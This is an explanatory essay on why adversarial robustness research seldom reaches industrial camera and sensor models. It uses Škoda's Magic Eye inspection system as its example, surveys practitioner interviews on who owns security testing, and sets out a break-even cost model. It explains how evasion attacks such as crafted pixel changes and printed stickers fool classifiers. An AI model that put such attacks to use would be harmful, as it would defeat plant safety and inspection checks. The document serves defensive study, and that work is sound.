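# Why adversarial robustness research in computer vision has rarely reached industrial predictive systems

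## Industrial prediction from cameras and sensors, and what adversarial robustness means

An industrial predictive system is a trained model that turns camera images or sensor readings into a forecast or judgement, which a plant uses in production, maintenance or machine control. Adversarial robustness is how well such a model keeps its accuracy when someone deliberately alters its inputs within stated limits. Computer-vision researchers have studied adversarial robustness since the early 2010s and have built attacks, defences and tests, but few of the companies that run industrial models use any of them.

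Predictive models still dominate industrial applications of AI, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning treats them separately from generative systems such as chatbots. The harm an attacker can do to a plant by fooling a predictive model depends largely on what happens after the model makes its prediction.

### What the predictions set in motion

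In visual defect inspection, a camera photographs each product and a model classifies it as sound or defective. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes a production line for disposable gas lighters where cameras and a neural network replaced manual inspection. The network checks for misaligned parts, surface cracks and assembly faults as the lighters move past. Flagged products are normally rejected or repaired, so a missed defect reaches the customer and a false alarm wastes a good part.

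Systems that forecast machine failures use signals recorded over time. In another case that Chigullapally and colleagues report, a model trained on three years of readings from industrial presses (electric current, hydraulic oil level, pressure, motor speed and temperature) predicted breakdowns up to a month ahead. Some systems estimate remaining useful life, the predicted time until a machine or part fails. Others only flag unusual readings. Audi has piloted one of these in its Neckarsulm paint shop, where software monitors machine and sensor data and alerts the plant's experts to anomalies. In either case, the output leads to a maintenance decision, which someone can usually question before acting on it.

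Machine perception removes that pause, because the model's output steers equipment directly. At the same Audi plant, a camera system finds weld spatter, small droplets of stray metal, on the underside of car bodies and marks each droplet with light. After a recent upgrade, a robot arm now grinds the droplets off. A false detection, which used to make a worker glance at the marked spot, can now send the grinder to sound metal, even if the detection model has not changed.

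### Škoda's Magic Eye

Magic Eye, a camera system at Škoda Auto's main plant in Mladá Boleslav, is documented well enough to serve as a running example. The Czech carmaker moves car bodies through the plant on an overhead conveyor, and Magic Eye's cameras ride along the conveyor and photograph it. According to the project page of Škoda Auto's in-house FabLab, *MAGIC EYE* (2022), the conveyor handles almost 1,250 cars a day over three shifts, has no back-up, and hangs several metres up, where maintenance workers have trouble reaching it. According to Škoda Auto's *"Magic Eye" camera system quickly identifies maintenance needs on the assembly line* (2023), the system checks parts including girders, bolts and cabling for wear, and blue light helps the software tell cracks from scratches.

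The fullest account is Škoda Auto's January 2022 article *Smart technology ensures the production line never stops*. Six cameras monitor the equipment, and a seventh reads QR codes to locate the device. A computer on the same frame runs ten neural networks in parallel on about 450,000 photographs per circuit of the line. Training took about three months. Engineers had to model some defects in a virtual environment because faults such as a cracked beam almost never occur. The networks recognise 14 types of defect, in about a hundred distinct conditions. AWS, the cloud supplier, gives 178 classes, which may be a later count. A further network, an autoencoder, is used to detect anything unfamiliar, such as metal shavings on the track.

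When the system finds an irregularity, it alerts a maintenance operator, who checks in an app whether the defect is real and then orders an immediate repair or schedules one for planned downtime. Magic Eye therefore has features of two of the uses above. It works from images, as inspection does, but it examines the production equipment rather than the cars, and it issues maintenance alerts without controlling the conveyor.

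### Adversarial examples and the limits on them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, though a person would judge it much as before. Let x be the original input, for instance the brightness of every pixel in a photograph of a bolt. Let y be the correct answer, f the model, and δ (delta) the alteration. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

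f(x) = y,  f(x + δ) ≠ y,  and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The last condition limits the size of the change. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change that a test allows the attacker, and it has meaning only with a specified measure of size. A common measure is the largest change to any single pixel, known as the max norm. Another is the straight-line distance between the two images, and a third is the number of altered pixels.

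A sensible budget also depends on the data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fooled a photograph classifier with an ε of 0.007, which in that model's units matched the smallest brightness step of an ordinary 8-bit image. For handwritten digits they allowed 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the digits easily after a change this large because the images are nearly pure black and white. The formula has no term for the human observer, so a small ε is only a proxy for the requirement that a person would judge the image as before, and somebody has to check that the proxy holds for the images at hand.

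Researchers search for δ in more than one way. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, chose a wrong answer in advance and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, set a maximum size for the change and pushed the model's score as far as possible to the wrong side of the decision threshold. They did this because if an input barely crosses the threshold, the system's owner can defeat it by moving the threshold slightly.

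### Who attacks, and with what knowledge

A budget is only one part of a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can change. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) divides attackers' aims into getting something past the system undetected, disrupting the system for its legitimate users, and extracting private information. Suppose, leaving aside whether such a person exists, that someone wants Magic Eye to pass a sheared bolt as sound. They know roughly what sort of network analyses the pictures, and they can attach printed film to the conveyor but cannot touch the computer. Changing any part of this threat model would change the appropriate test. For example, an attacker who wanted to flood the operator with false alarms would need a different alteration and would do a different kind of harm.

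Attacks are conventionally divided into three types by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its internal parameters and training data. Few real attackers know this much, but according to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Grey-box attacks fall in between, but definitions vary. NIST's grey-box attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) instead describes an attacker who has the training data but does not know the architecture. This attacker trains a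 substitute model on the data and hopes that inputs that cause errors in the substitute will also cause errors in the target.

Biggio and Roli object to reading "black-box" as meaning that an attacker needs to know nothing. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows at least that the inputs are pixels and roughly what the training pictures showed. A black-box attack also requires query access. A public image-recognition service returns a result to anyone who sends it a picture, but Magic Eye's alerts go to Škoda's maintenance staff, so an outsider who stuck something to a girder to fool the system would have no obvious way to learn whether it had worked.

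Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is the share on inputs altered by a stated attack. In an invented example, a bolt classifier judges 980 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and 610 of the same 1,000 after an attack with a given ε. Its clean accuracy is 98% and its robust accuracy against that attack is 61%. A better attack with the same ε might lower the robust accuracy to 20%, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best attacker. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences tested against weak attackers, which stronger attacks then broke. It calls for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

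Accuracy on clean data and accuracy under attack can also rank models differently. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against increasing attack strength, and give an example with two hypothetical classifiers. The classifier that is more accurate on clean data becomes the less accurate one once the attack is strong enough, so which one to buy depends on how strong an attack the buyer expects.

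### Four small changes

A linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, is enough to show why alterations too small to notice can matter. An invented example reads four brightness values around a bolt, each between 0 and 1, adds 0.45 to their weighted sum, and outputs "worn" if the total is above zero. For the original values, the score is 1.20 − 1.20 + 0.50 − 0.60 + 0.45 = 0.35, and the model correctly classifies the bolt as worn.

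The attacker may change each value by at most 0.05. To lower the score, they decrease every value with a positive weight and increase every value with a negative weight.

| Reading | Weight | Original value | Altered value | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.10 |

Together, the four changes lower the score by 0.40, from 0.35 to −0.05, so the worn bolt passes as sound. The most damaging single change accounts for only 0.15 of that drop. The direction of the changes matters as much as their size. This is the only one of the sixteen ways to shift all four readings up or down by 0.05 that changes the answer. The average effect on the score across all sixteen is zero because the positive and negative effects cancel.

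Goodfellow and colleagues show that if a linear model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who changes each input by ε can shift the score by ε × m × n. In the table, this is 0.05 × 2 × 4 = 0.40. The shift grows with the number of inputs even when the change to each input stays the same, so it can be large for a photograph, which has many pixels. Their logistic regression, a simple linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of attacked ones.

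Random noise harms a classifier far less than changes crafted to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Crafted changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%.

The arithmetic is exact for a linear model, but it is less certain that it also explains the failures of deep networks, the many-layered models that plants use for images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave almost linearly near any input. A later paper, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), checked this directly and reported that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear regions, which contradicts the assumption. The attack that the linear argument inspired still works on deep networks. The four-input case is best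 taken as showing that small changes can accumulate, not as a full theory of why they do so in a deep network.

### Where the research came from

Research on adversarial robustness began before the topic became well known in computer vision. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Around 2013, two groups independently used a model's gradient, which shows how changing each input changes the score, to search for such changes automatically. Biggio and colleagues did this for detectors of malicious PDF files, and Szegedy and colleagues did it for networks that recognise objects in photographs, coining the term "adversarial examples". The literature then grew quickly. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on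 attacks against machine learning posted to one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Unlike spam filters, which from the start faced people who earned money by getting past them, the photograph classifiers of 2013 had no such opponents. Researchers were interested in what the classifiers' errors revealed about how networks learn.

### A dusty lens, a sticker and a stolen password

Magic Eye could miss a worn bolt for reasons unrelated to adversarial examples. For instance, dust on the lens could blur its images. Natural robustness is how well a model copes with unintended changes like this, and researchers treat it separately from adversarial robustness. *AR2* (2025), a paper on repairing image classifiers, distinguishes resistance to noise, blur and weather from resistance to crafted changes. Natural robustness is simple to test. *Snap, Segment, Deploy* (2025) reports tests of a detector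 for a wearable industrial assistant on ten artificially degraded versions of every image, with changes that included blur, noise and altered lighting. Accuracy can fall sharply even without an attacker. A crop-disease classifier in *AgroVisNet* (2026) scored 99.57% on clean photographs and stayed above 90% through four increasing levels of blur, but fell to 64.06% at the fifth.

Training a network to handle random disturbances such as dust does little to protect it against an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network normally and others on images with random noise of the same maximum size as their attack. The normal network failed on 89.4% of attacked digits, and the networks trained with noise failed on 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Adversarial training, which means training on attacked versions of the data, cut the failure rate to 17.9%.

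Suppose someone puts a printed sticker beside the bolt, and its pattern makes the network classify the part as sound. This is a physical adversarial attack. NIST cites an experiment in which black and white stickers on road signs caused a classifier to misread the signs. A sticker changes a few pixels a great deal instead of changing all of them slightly, so a tester would limit its area and not the change per pixel. It also has to keep working as distance, angle and light vary. The attack still fits the definition, since a person would see the sticker and recognise the worn bolt anyway. Covering the crack with the sticker would be ordinary concealment, because a human inspector would miss the crack too.

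An attacker with a stolen password can log in and delete a correct alert, which is easier than fooling the model. NIST leaves attacks on the platform around a model to conventional cybersecurity. Plants have many weaknesses of this kind, and even a perfectly robust model would not fix them. Chigullapally and colleagues point to devices that arrive with default passwords, and to software updates that operators delay or skip because installing them would stop the production line.

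Functional safety applies to all these cases. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), in the entry *functional safety* in Electropedia (2013), defines it as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. It covers dangerous failures, whatever their cause. If a perception model must halt a robot arm when a hand comes within reach, anything that prevents the halt is a safety problem, whether it is dust, a sticker or an intruder. A missed bolt that only stops production would not be a safety problem. Engineers in this field usually think about random hardware faults and systematic faults such as software errors, the two sources of dangerous failure that IEC (2022) names. A sticker fits that division awkwardly because the weakness was in the software from the beginning but causes a failure only when somebody decides to exploit it.

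### Three meanings of adoption

A company can "adopt" adversarial robustness in at least three senses. In the narrowest, it deploys a robust model, which its developers might build using adversarial training or a certified defence. A certified defence proves that no change within the perturbation budget can alter the model's answer on a given input. To deploy robust models, Škoda would have to retrain or replace some of the ten networks. NIST warns that the leading methods have drawbacks, mainly lower accuracy or heavy computation.

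A company can also test its existing model against attacks and keep the model whatever the result. Škoda could do this at its FabLab, which has built a simulated section of the assembly line. According to Škoda Auto, engineers can use it to try camera settings, adjust the system and imitate damage. Testing attacks that use printed stickers would add little work.

Or the company can redesign the surrounding system so that a successful attack matters less. Some of this protection may already exist for unrelated reasons. Magic Eye's operator checks every alert, so a false alarm wastes little more than a few minutes of the operator's time, at least until there are many of them. This check doesn't help with a missed bolt, because no alert reaches the operator. Protection there has to come from something that does not rely on the same pictures, such as a vibration sensor or a person with a torch.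 AWS reports that before Magic Eye, Škoda examined the equipment at scheduled inspections or once a malfunction was serious enough to affect the line. If the scheduled inspections continue, they limit how long an attack on the camera system could hide a worn part.

Evidence about one of these practices is of little use in judging the others. A count of adversarially trained models in factories would record a plant that relies on careful independent inspections as a non-adopter. Yet that plant may be less vulnerable to an adversarial sticker than one that bought a robust model and stopped using inspectors.

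## Interviews with practitioners on who is responsible for security testing

Since 2020, five groups of researchers have published interviews or online surveys of people who build machine-learning models for a living, and all five found that few practitioners protect their models against deliberate attack. The samples are small, and only a handful of the participants worked on anything like a factory camera.

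### How few defend their models

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, three secured their machine-learning systems. The paper's introduction instead reports that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools, but on either count only about one organisation in nine had protection. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem, all of them large companies or government bodies.

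The sample leaned towards security-conscious organisations. Ten were cybersecurity firms, and the closest to a manufacturer was a food processor. Asked which attack would do the most harm, ten organisations chose poisoning, which corrupts a model's training data. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose physical ones, such as stickers. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that this may be because the organisations had no physical products like cars or drones. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which attacks should concern a plant with a camera-guided robot arm.

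*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports an open online survey that ran from July to October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who clicked on the link, 94 finished the questionnaire, and 83 remained after the researchers removed students. Respondents were unpaid, so they were probably more interested in security than their colleagues. Even so, 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks in the survey, which included evasion (the use of adversarial examples). Between 10% and 20% had done something practical about a given attack, but the paper is inconsistent on whether that means building a defence or trying out the attack. Average awareness was lowest among people who worked with sensor readings, although it differed only slightly between types of data.

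*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of the five studies, but its evidence is thin and probably older than its date. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals online, some of whom they had recruited at a conference in March 2023. Five of the 12 had come across a security weakness in a machine-learning project. Kakkad and colleagues also report that people with a security background are more concerned about attacks on models. However, in the survey item behind this result, as printed, respondents were asked whether machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem", and agreeing with that does not indicate concern about attacks.

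Some companies are protected by accident, as Škoda is when an operator checks Magic Eye's alerts. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European firms with fewer than 200 employees and asked them to draw their systems. (Two multinationals had refused to take part after internal risk assessments.) Eight of the 15 mentioned a measure that makes a model harder to attack, but they often used it for another purpose. Three firms, for instance, had people in the loop for reasons unrelated to security.

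### Why 21 practitioners had almost no defences

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the reasons. The researchers interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for 80 minutes on average. They already knew one pilot interviewee and recruited the rest on Upwork, a freelancing platform, where they advertised the interview as a job paying $89. The advertisement did not mention security, and the interviewers asked about each person's training and current project before raising the subject.

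Nearly half of the participants did not know that adversarial machine learning existed as a field. Only one had built a defence, and none monitored a model for attacks. The researchers' definition of the field also included poisoning and the theft of training data, so the neglect extended beyond adversarial examples.

Mink and colleagues group the reasons into three barriers: practitioners rarely encounter the subject, they cannot judge their own risk, and their organisations give them little reason or opportunity to act.

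Participants learned about new topics mainly when a project, a compulsory course or a degree required it, and these almost never covered attacks on models. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. One participant had taken security courses only because large clients wanted the certificates, and Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate in adversarial machine learning that a client could have asked for. Research papers were the main source of detailed information, but several people found them hard to read and harder to apply. Others had heard of the subject only by chance, on podcasts or social media.

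Participants also had trouble judging their own risk because their routine checks were not designed to reveal it. They measured accuracy on ordinary data, tried unusual inputs such as very large numbers, and sometimes waited for a client to complain. Only one had deliberately tested a model against attacks. Some also misunderstood what an attack requires. One participant, whose company let customers send inputs to its models over the internet, believed that only someone who had broken into the company's internal systems could create adversarial examples, but a black-box attacker could have done so through the public interface alone.

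The organisational barrier concerns responsibility most directly. The people who collected data often did not know what the modellers would do with it, and the modellers did not know how others had checked the data. Several participants had no contact with their company's security staff. When the interviewers asked who should deal with attacks, one participant named the security programmer, another the web developers, and a third the security or IT staff. A fourth said that the company's owner would be responsible for a breach. The people named may not have known that they were considered responsible.

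Even willing teams had other demands on their time. One participant described projects so short that there was "no time nor energy" for defences. Several said they would look for a ready-made defence in the software libraries they already used, but none knew of any existing tools.

The sample limits how far these findings generalize. Mink and colleagues set out to identify barriers, not to measure how common they are, so "20 of 21" is not an estimate of the percentage across industry. Freelancers may also know less than permanent employees about who does what inside a company, so a participant who says that nobody handles security may never have met the person who does.

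### Car parts, maintenance images, oil and defence

Three of the 21 participants worked on tasks close to industrial prediction. One classified maintenance images that customers supplied, which is the closest match to Magic Eye in any of the five studies. Mink and colleagues do not quote this participant, who appears only in the totals.

Another participant built models to detect faulty car parts and to make financial forecasts. This person thought of security as preventing data leaks and saw no risk specific to models. Yet their team did something close to adversarial testing, in which colleagues could give a new model any input they liked and the participant offered them "a treat if you can break the model". This is a good way to find careless mistakes, but it would probably miss a crafted attack because few combinations of changes alter the answer, as in the four-value bolt example.

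The third participant classified types of oil and gas reserve, a geological task rather than a maintenance one. When told about attacks on models, they said the subject was important and they might look for a course. They also said they usually had no part in gathering the data and tried to follow the company's rules. If those rules don't mention attacks, taking a course will not by itself lead to security testing.

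By contrast, a participant who worked for a defence intelligence agency said their team saw attacks "all the time" and had colleagues who specialised in the security of machine learning. Even there, clients often did not ask for protection, and the team had to insist on it and persuade outside data providers that the threat was real. The same participant estimated that adequate defence takes three or four specialists and costs millions of dollars a year, which smaller firms on tight budgets could not afford.

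Defence work doesn't necessarily make people take attacks seriously. Another of the 21 had worked on radar for a defence contractor and considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". The intelligence team seems to have differed because it had regular contact with attackers and with colleagues who knew what to do about them, which people in any sector can lack.

### Who would test a factory camera?

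Škoda ran the Magic Eye project through its own FabLab, so one company has the conveyor, the photographs and the engineers. Many plants buy such systems instead. Suppose another carmaker orders a similar system from a system integrator, a firm that combines cameras, software and machinery into a working installation. The integrator buys the cameras from one company and the defect-recognition model from another. The table shows one plausible example of how the things needed to test the system might be divided among these companies, though real contracts vary.

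| Party | Access to the model | Access to plant images | Budget | Power to stop the line | Whom it may expect to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera maker | None | None | The camera only | None | The model supplier |
| Model supplier | Full | The training images | Development, until delivery | None | The plant, which controls who gets near the conveyor |
| System integrator | Perhaps only a sealed file | During installation | Installation, until handover | During installation, by agreement | The model supplier |
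| Plant engineering | Can run it but may not see inside | Full | Production and maintenance | Yes | The supplier, the integrator or IT security |
| IT security | None by default | On request | Networks and computers | Rarely | Whoever built the model |

A white-box test requires the model's internal parameters, which the supplier has and may regard as a trade secret, while a physical test requires access to the plant's conveyor. If a sticker made the model pass a worn bolt, only the plant could decide whether to keep using the system. The supplier would then have to retrain the model, possibly after its contract had ended.

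Plant engineering could still run a crude test on its own, without seeing inside the model. Maintenance staff could print some patterns, stick them beside a part with a known defect and see whether the alert still appeared. The test could reveal a weakness, but it might miss a well-designed attack, so passing it would prove little. However, a maintenance engineer has no particular reason to think of such a test, and may assume that the supplier dealt with these problems before delivery.

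Practitioners in the interviews and surveys describe such assumptions. A respondent in Siva Kumar and colleagues' study bought machine learning as an online service and expected the provider to supply robust models. Some security analysts in the same study assumed that Google or Facebook had already tested their popular machine-learning libraries against such attacks. One of Boenisch and colleagues' respondents relied on cloud companies and hoped that "their default security support is enough". In the other direction, an employee of a healthcare firm told Bieringer and colleagues that the main weakness would probably be a compromised client. Nobody has followed a single installation through all its suppliers to see whether the assumptions form a full circle, but each link has at least one documented example.

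Experts disagree about where the responsibility should lie. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on AI risks in general. One of them, writing anonymously, objected to the consensus that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. In this expert's view, the vulnerability is in the whole system, so the organisation that deploys the model has to manage it. Both positions have something to recommend them in the carmaker's case. The supplier is the only party that can change the model, but only the plant knows what happens after a missed bolt. Until a contract settles the matter, the plant can cite the consensus and the supplier can cite the objection. (Laws and standards also assign some duties, which is a separate subject.)

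Putting everything in one company solves the problem of access, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for security testing. Many of Mink and colleagues' participants described teams within a single firm that never spoke to each other. Microsoft did assign the task. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), it officially set up an AI red team in 2018, made up of employees who attack the company's own systems. Evasion attacks on conventional predictive models were one of the team's two original concerns. The team grew out of existing security teams at a software company with many AI products. A plant with one inspection camera could hardly justify the same arrangement, but it could make one person responsible for asking the supplier for test results.

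### After somebody reports a flaw

Ordinary software has an established routine for security flaws. A researcher reports the flaw, and it receives a number in a public register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), usually with a severity score out of ten. The software's maker releases a patch, and users can look up the number, check whether they have the affected version and install the fix. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite CVE-2020-0674, a flaw in the Internet Explorer browser with a score of 7.5.

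In 2020 there was no comparable routine for weaknesses in trained models. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to start registering them in a system like CVE. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) called for a similar shared database of model failures. Practice may have changed since, but two of the difficulties are likely to last.

A severity score is hard to assign because the harm from an error depends on the installation as much as on the model. A public register of flaws also helps most when many people use the same product. A bug in a popular machine-learning library affects many users and can receive a number like any other software bug. A model trained on photographs of one conveyor may have no users outside the plant, so nobody else needs the warning. If a supplier sells the same model to fifty plants, however, its customers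 would benefit from a register.

People who find flaws also need someone to report them to. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a paper comparing red teams for AI with those in conventional security, recommends that finders and system owners agree in advance that finders will disclose flaws and owners will receive the reports. It notes that the usage policies of leading AI providers often do not protect researchers who test in good faith. At a carmaker's plant, by contrast, security guards would probably stop a visitor who tried stickers on the conveyor without permission, so any such report will almost certainly come from an insider or a contractor.

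Suppose an engineer reports that a certain sticker hides worn bolts. A software patch usually changes a few identifiable lines of code, and programmers can test the functions that depend on them. Retraining the model to fix the problem can change millions of numerical parameters at once, with no line of code to inspect. The new model may resist that sticker but fail on a slightly different one, or it may be worse at finding cracked beams. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that it is unclear how to verify that a "patched" model is as accurate as the old one and free of the old weakness, because attacks that work on one model often work on others. For a system like Magic Eye, the check would have to cover every type of defect, including the rarest.

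Software that uses the model's output can cause further trouble. Evtimov and colleagues had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users (they do not name the product) and found that other code often depended on the outputs following a particular distribution. Suppose a plant's model gives a worn bolt a wear score of 0.85, and the maintenance app raises an alert above 0.80. After retraining, the model distinguishes worn bolts from sound ones just as well but gives the same bolt 0.75, so the alert disappears until somebody adjusts the threshold. In the systems Evtimov and colleagues examined, engineers sometimes had to run old and new versions in parallel until they had enough new data, and security weaknesses often persisted for long periods.

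They advised leaving the model unchanged and adding separate checks around it, which engineers can update quickly when a new attack appears. One possible check relies on the fact that physical attacks on video tend to fool the model in some frames and not in others. If a plant's camera takes several overlapping pictures of each bolt, software could flag any bolt whose classification keeps changing. The plant's engineers could add this check without waiting for the supplier, although an attacker who knew about it might design a sticker that works more consistently.

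A company can also switch the system off, as Microsoft did with Tay, a chatbot that users had taught to post abusive messages. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that this is not possible for every system, especially those running on equipment outside a data centre. A monitoring system like Magic Eye is among the easier systems to switch off, because the conveyor can run without it and maintenance staff can go back to scheduled inspections. Switching off a vision system that guides a robot arm would stop the arm as well.

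### Ignorance or no mandate?

Most practitioners who have heard of attacks still do not defend their models against them, so lack of awareness cannot be the only reason for the neglect. More than half of Mink and colleagues' participants knew of the field, but only one had built a defence. About three quarters of Boenisch and colleagues' respondents had heard of at least one of the four attacks, but few had ever used adversarial training.

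Many people evidently know that attacks on models exist but don't know what to do about them. Three of Mink and colleagues' participants had come across such attacks in university courses, but none could describe a specific defence. Most of the 28 organisations in Siva Kumar and colleagues' study wanted guidance, and only five claimed a working knowledge of the field.

Practitioners' lack of a mandate to work on security explains some findings that their lack of knowledge does not. All 28 of those organisations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, yet only six would assign anyone to work on it. In Boenisch and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents called the security of their models important or very important, but those who rated it highly did not tend to know more about it. This is what one would expect if people approve of security in general but nobody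 asks them to work on it.

A survey by Boenisch and colleagues seems to contradict Mink and colleagues' account of undefined responsibility. Asked who looks after the security of models at their workplace, some respondents at companies of every size answered "nobody", but in most cases the respondent, a group or a designated expert had the job. Part of the difference may lie in the question, since "security" can mean passwords and access rights, and conventional measures such as access control were among the most widely used in the survey. A person responsible for a model's security in that sense may never test it with an adversarial example.

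Some practitioners know about attacks but think they don't matter. Seven of Bieringer and colleagues' 15 participants doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability, and four placed the responsibility elsewhere. A security analyst in Siva Kumar and colleagues' study ranked targeted phishing and malware as the top threats and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Evtimov and colleagues, who were trying to improve the security of such models, agreed that the tiny pixel changes in most research papers are not a significant concern for deployed systems, and thought cruder attacks more likely. *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 practitioners, found that how much an organisation defends itself depends on whether it has encountered threats or expects to become a target.

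Lack of a mandate therefore explains more than lack of knowledge does. In many companies, the most likely reason for it is that the people who could give a mandate see no attacker. They may be right, or they may be making a mistake like that of the participant who thought an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems. That belief was wrong for a company with a public interface. It would be closer to the truth for Magic Eye, which outsiders cannot query, but it still wouldn't account for the printed sticker. Interviews can show what people believe about attackers, but other evidence is needed to determine whether they are correct.

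The explanations also suggest different remedies: courses and better tools for ignorance, and a named person with time and a budget for a missing mandate. Mink and colleagues recommend both, along with lightweight monitoring that would at least show managers whether anyone is attacking. Several interviewees became interested as soon as an interviewer explained the problem, and some of Bieringer and colleagues' participants asked afterwards how to defend against particular attacks. Neither research team reports whether anyone then changed anything at work.

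Anyone given the task would still have to argue about accuracy, because some defences make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. One participant interviewed by Mink and colleagues thought customers would accept this if an attack could make the whole project collapse. Another, who worked on financial predictions, said accuracy mattered too much to the client and the security staff would have to adapt to the modellers.

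## A cost model of when a robust model is worth buying

How much accuracy a company should give up for protection depends on how often attacks occur and what they cost. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) reduced the choice to a short calculation and concluded that most companies should maximise accuracy for now and manage the risk of attack by other means.

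### The break-even condition

The calculation compares an ordinary model with a robust one doing the same job, and uses six quantities:

- A is the ordinary model's clean accuracy.
- p is the share of all predictions that are under attack.
- z is the accuracy lost by switching to the robust model, which therefore has accuracy A − z.
- c_n is the cost of an ordinary error.
- c_a is the cost of an error that an attacker causes.
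- D is the extra cost of building and running the robust model, per prediction.

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that no attack on the robust model does. The robust model still makes mistakes on attacked inputs, but only as often as on any others. Leaving D aside for the moment, the average cost of errors per prediction is

ordinary model: (1 − p)·c_n·(1 − A) + p·c_a

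robust model: (1 − p)·c_n·(1 − A + z) + p·c_a·(1 − A + z)

Subtracting the second line from the first and setting the difference to zero gives the break-even condition:

p·c_a·(A − z) = (1 − p)·c_n·z

The left side is the saving from attacks that the robust model withstands, and the right side is the cost of its additional mistakes on unattacked inputs.

If both kinds of error cost the same, c_a and c_n cancel, leaving p·A − p·z = z − p·z, so z = A·p. In the paper's example, an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions are under attack. The robust model can then lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. Out of 10,000 predictions, the ordinary model gets 595 wrong: 5% of the 9,900 normal ones and all 100 attacked ones. A robust model with 94.05% accuracy also gets 595 wrong, which is 5.95% of all 10,000.

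### One attack per million photographs

Suppose, with invented figures, that Magic Eye's networks are 99% accurate, that one photograph in a million is under attack, and that an error on an attacked photograph costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error. The higher cost is plausible because an ordinary miss caused by glare may correct itself on the next circuit, whereas a sticker can hide the bolt for as long as it stays up.

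The permitted loss of accuracy is then only about 0.01 percentage points. In a million photographs, the robust model prevents roughly one error caused by an attack, which counts as much as 100 ordinary errors. Losing 0.01 points of accuracy adds 100 ordinary errors and cancels the gain.

Magic Eye takes about 450,000 photographs per circuit, so an attack rate of one in a million means roughly one attacked photograph every two circuits, which is not a particularly low rate here. The next table shows the largest accuracy loss, in percentage points, at which a robust model would still break even for other attack rates and costs, with A still at 99%.

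| Share of photographs attacked | Attacked error costs the same | 100 times as much | 10,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 49.5 |

For comparison, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that robust image classifiers lost an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the benchmark, relative to ordinary classifiers of the same or similar design. Only two of the nine entries show a loss greater than 3.5 points.

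An earlier calculation with real models gave a similar result. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduced a comparison of one undefended image classifier with two defended ones. One defended model was the best choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and used only the type of attack in the test. The other defended model was not the best choice at any attack rate.

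### Adding the cost of building it

If both kinds of error cost the same amount c, the robust model saves c·(A·p − z) per prediction. It pays for itself when this equals D, so the break-even cost of an error is

c = D / (A·p − z)

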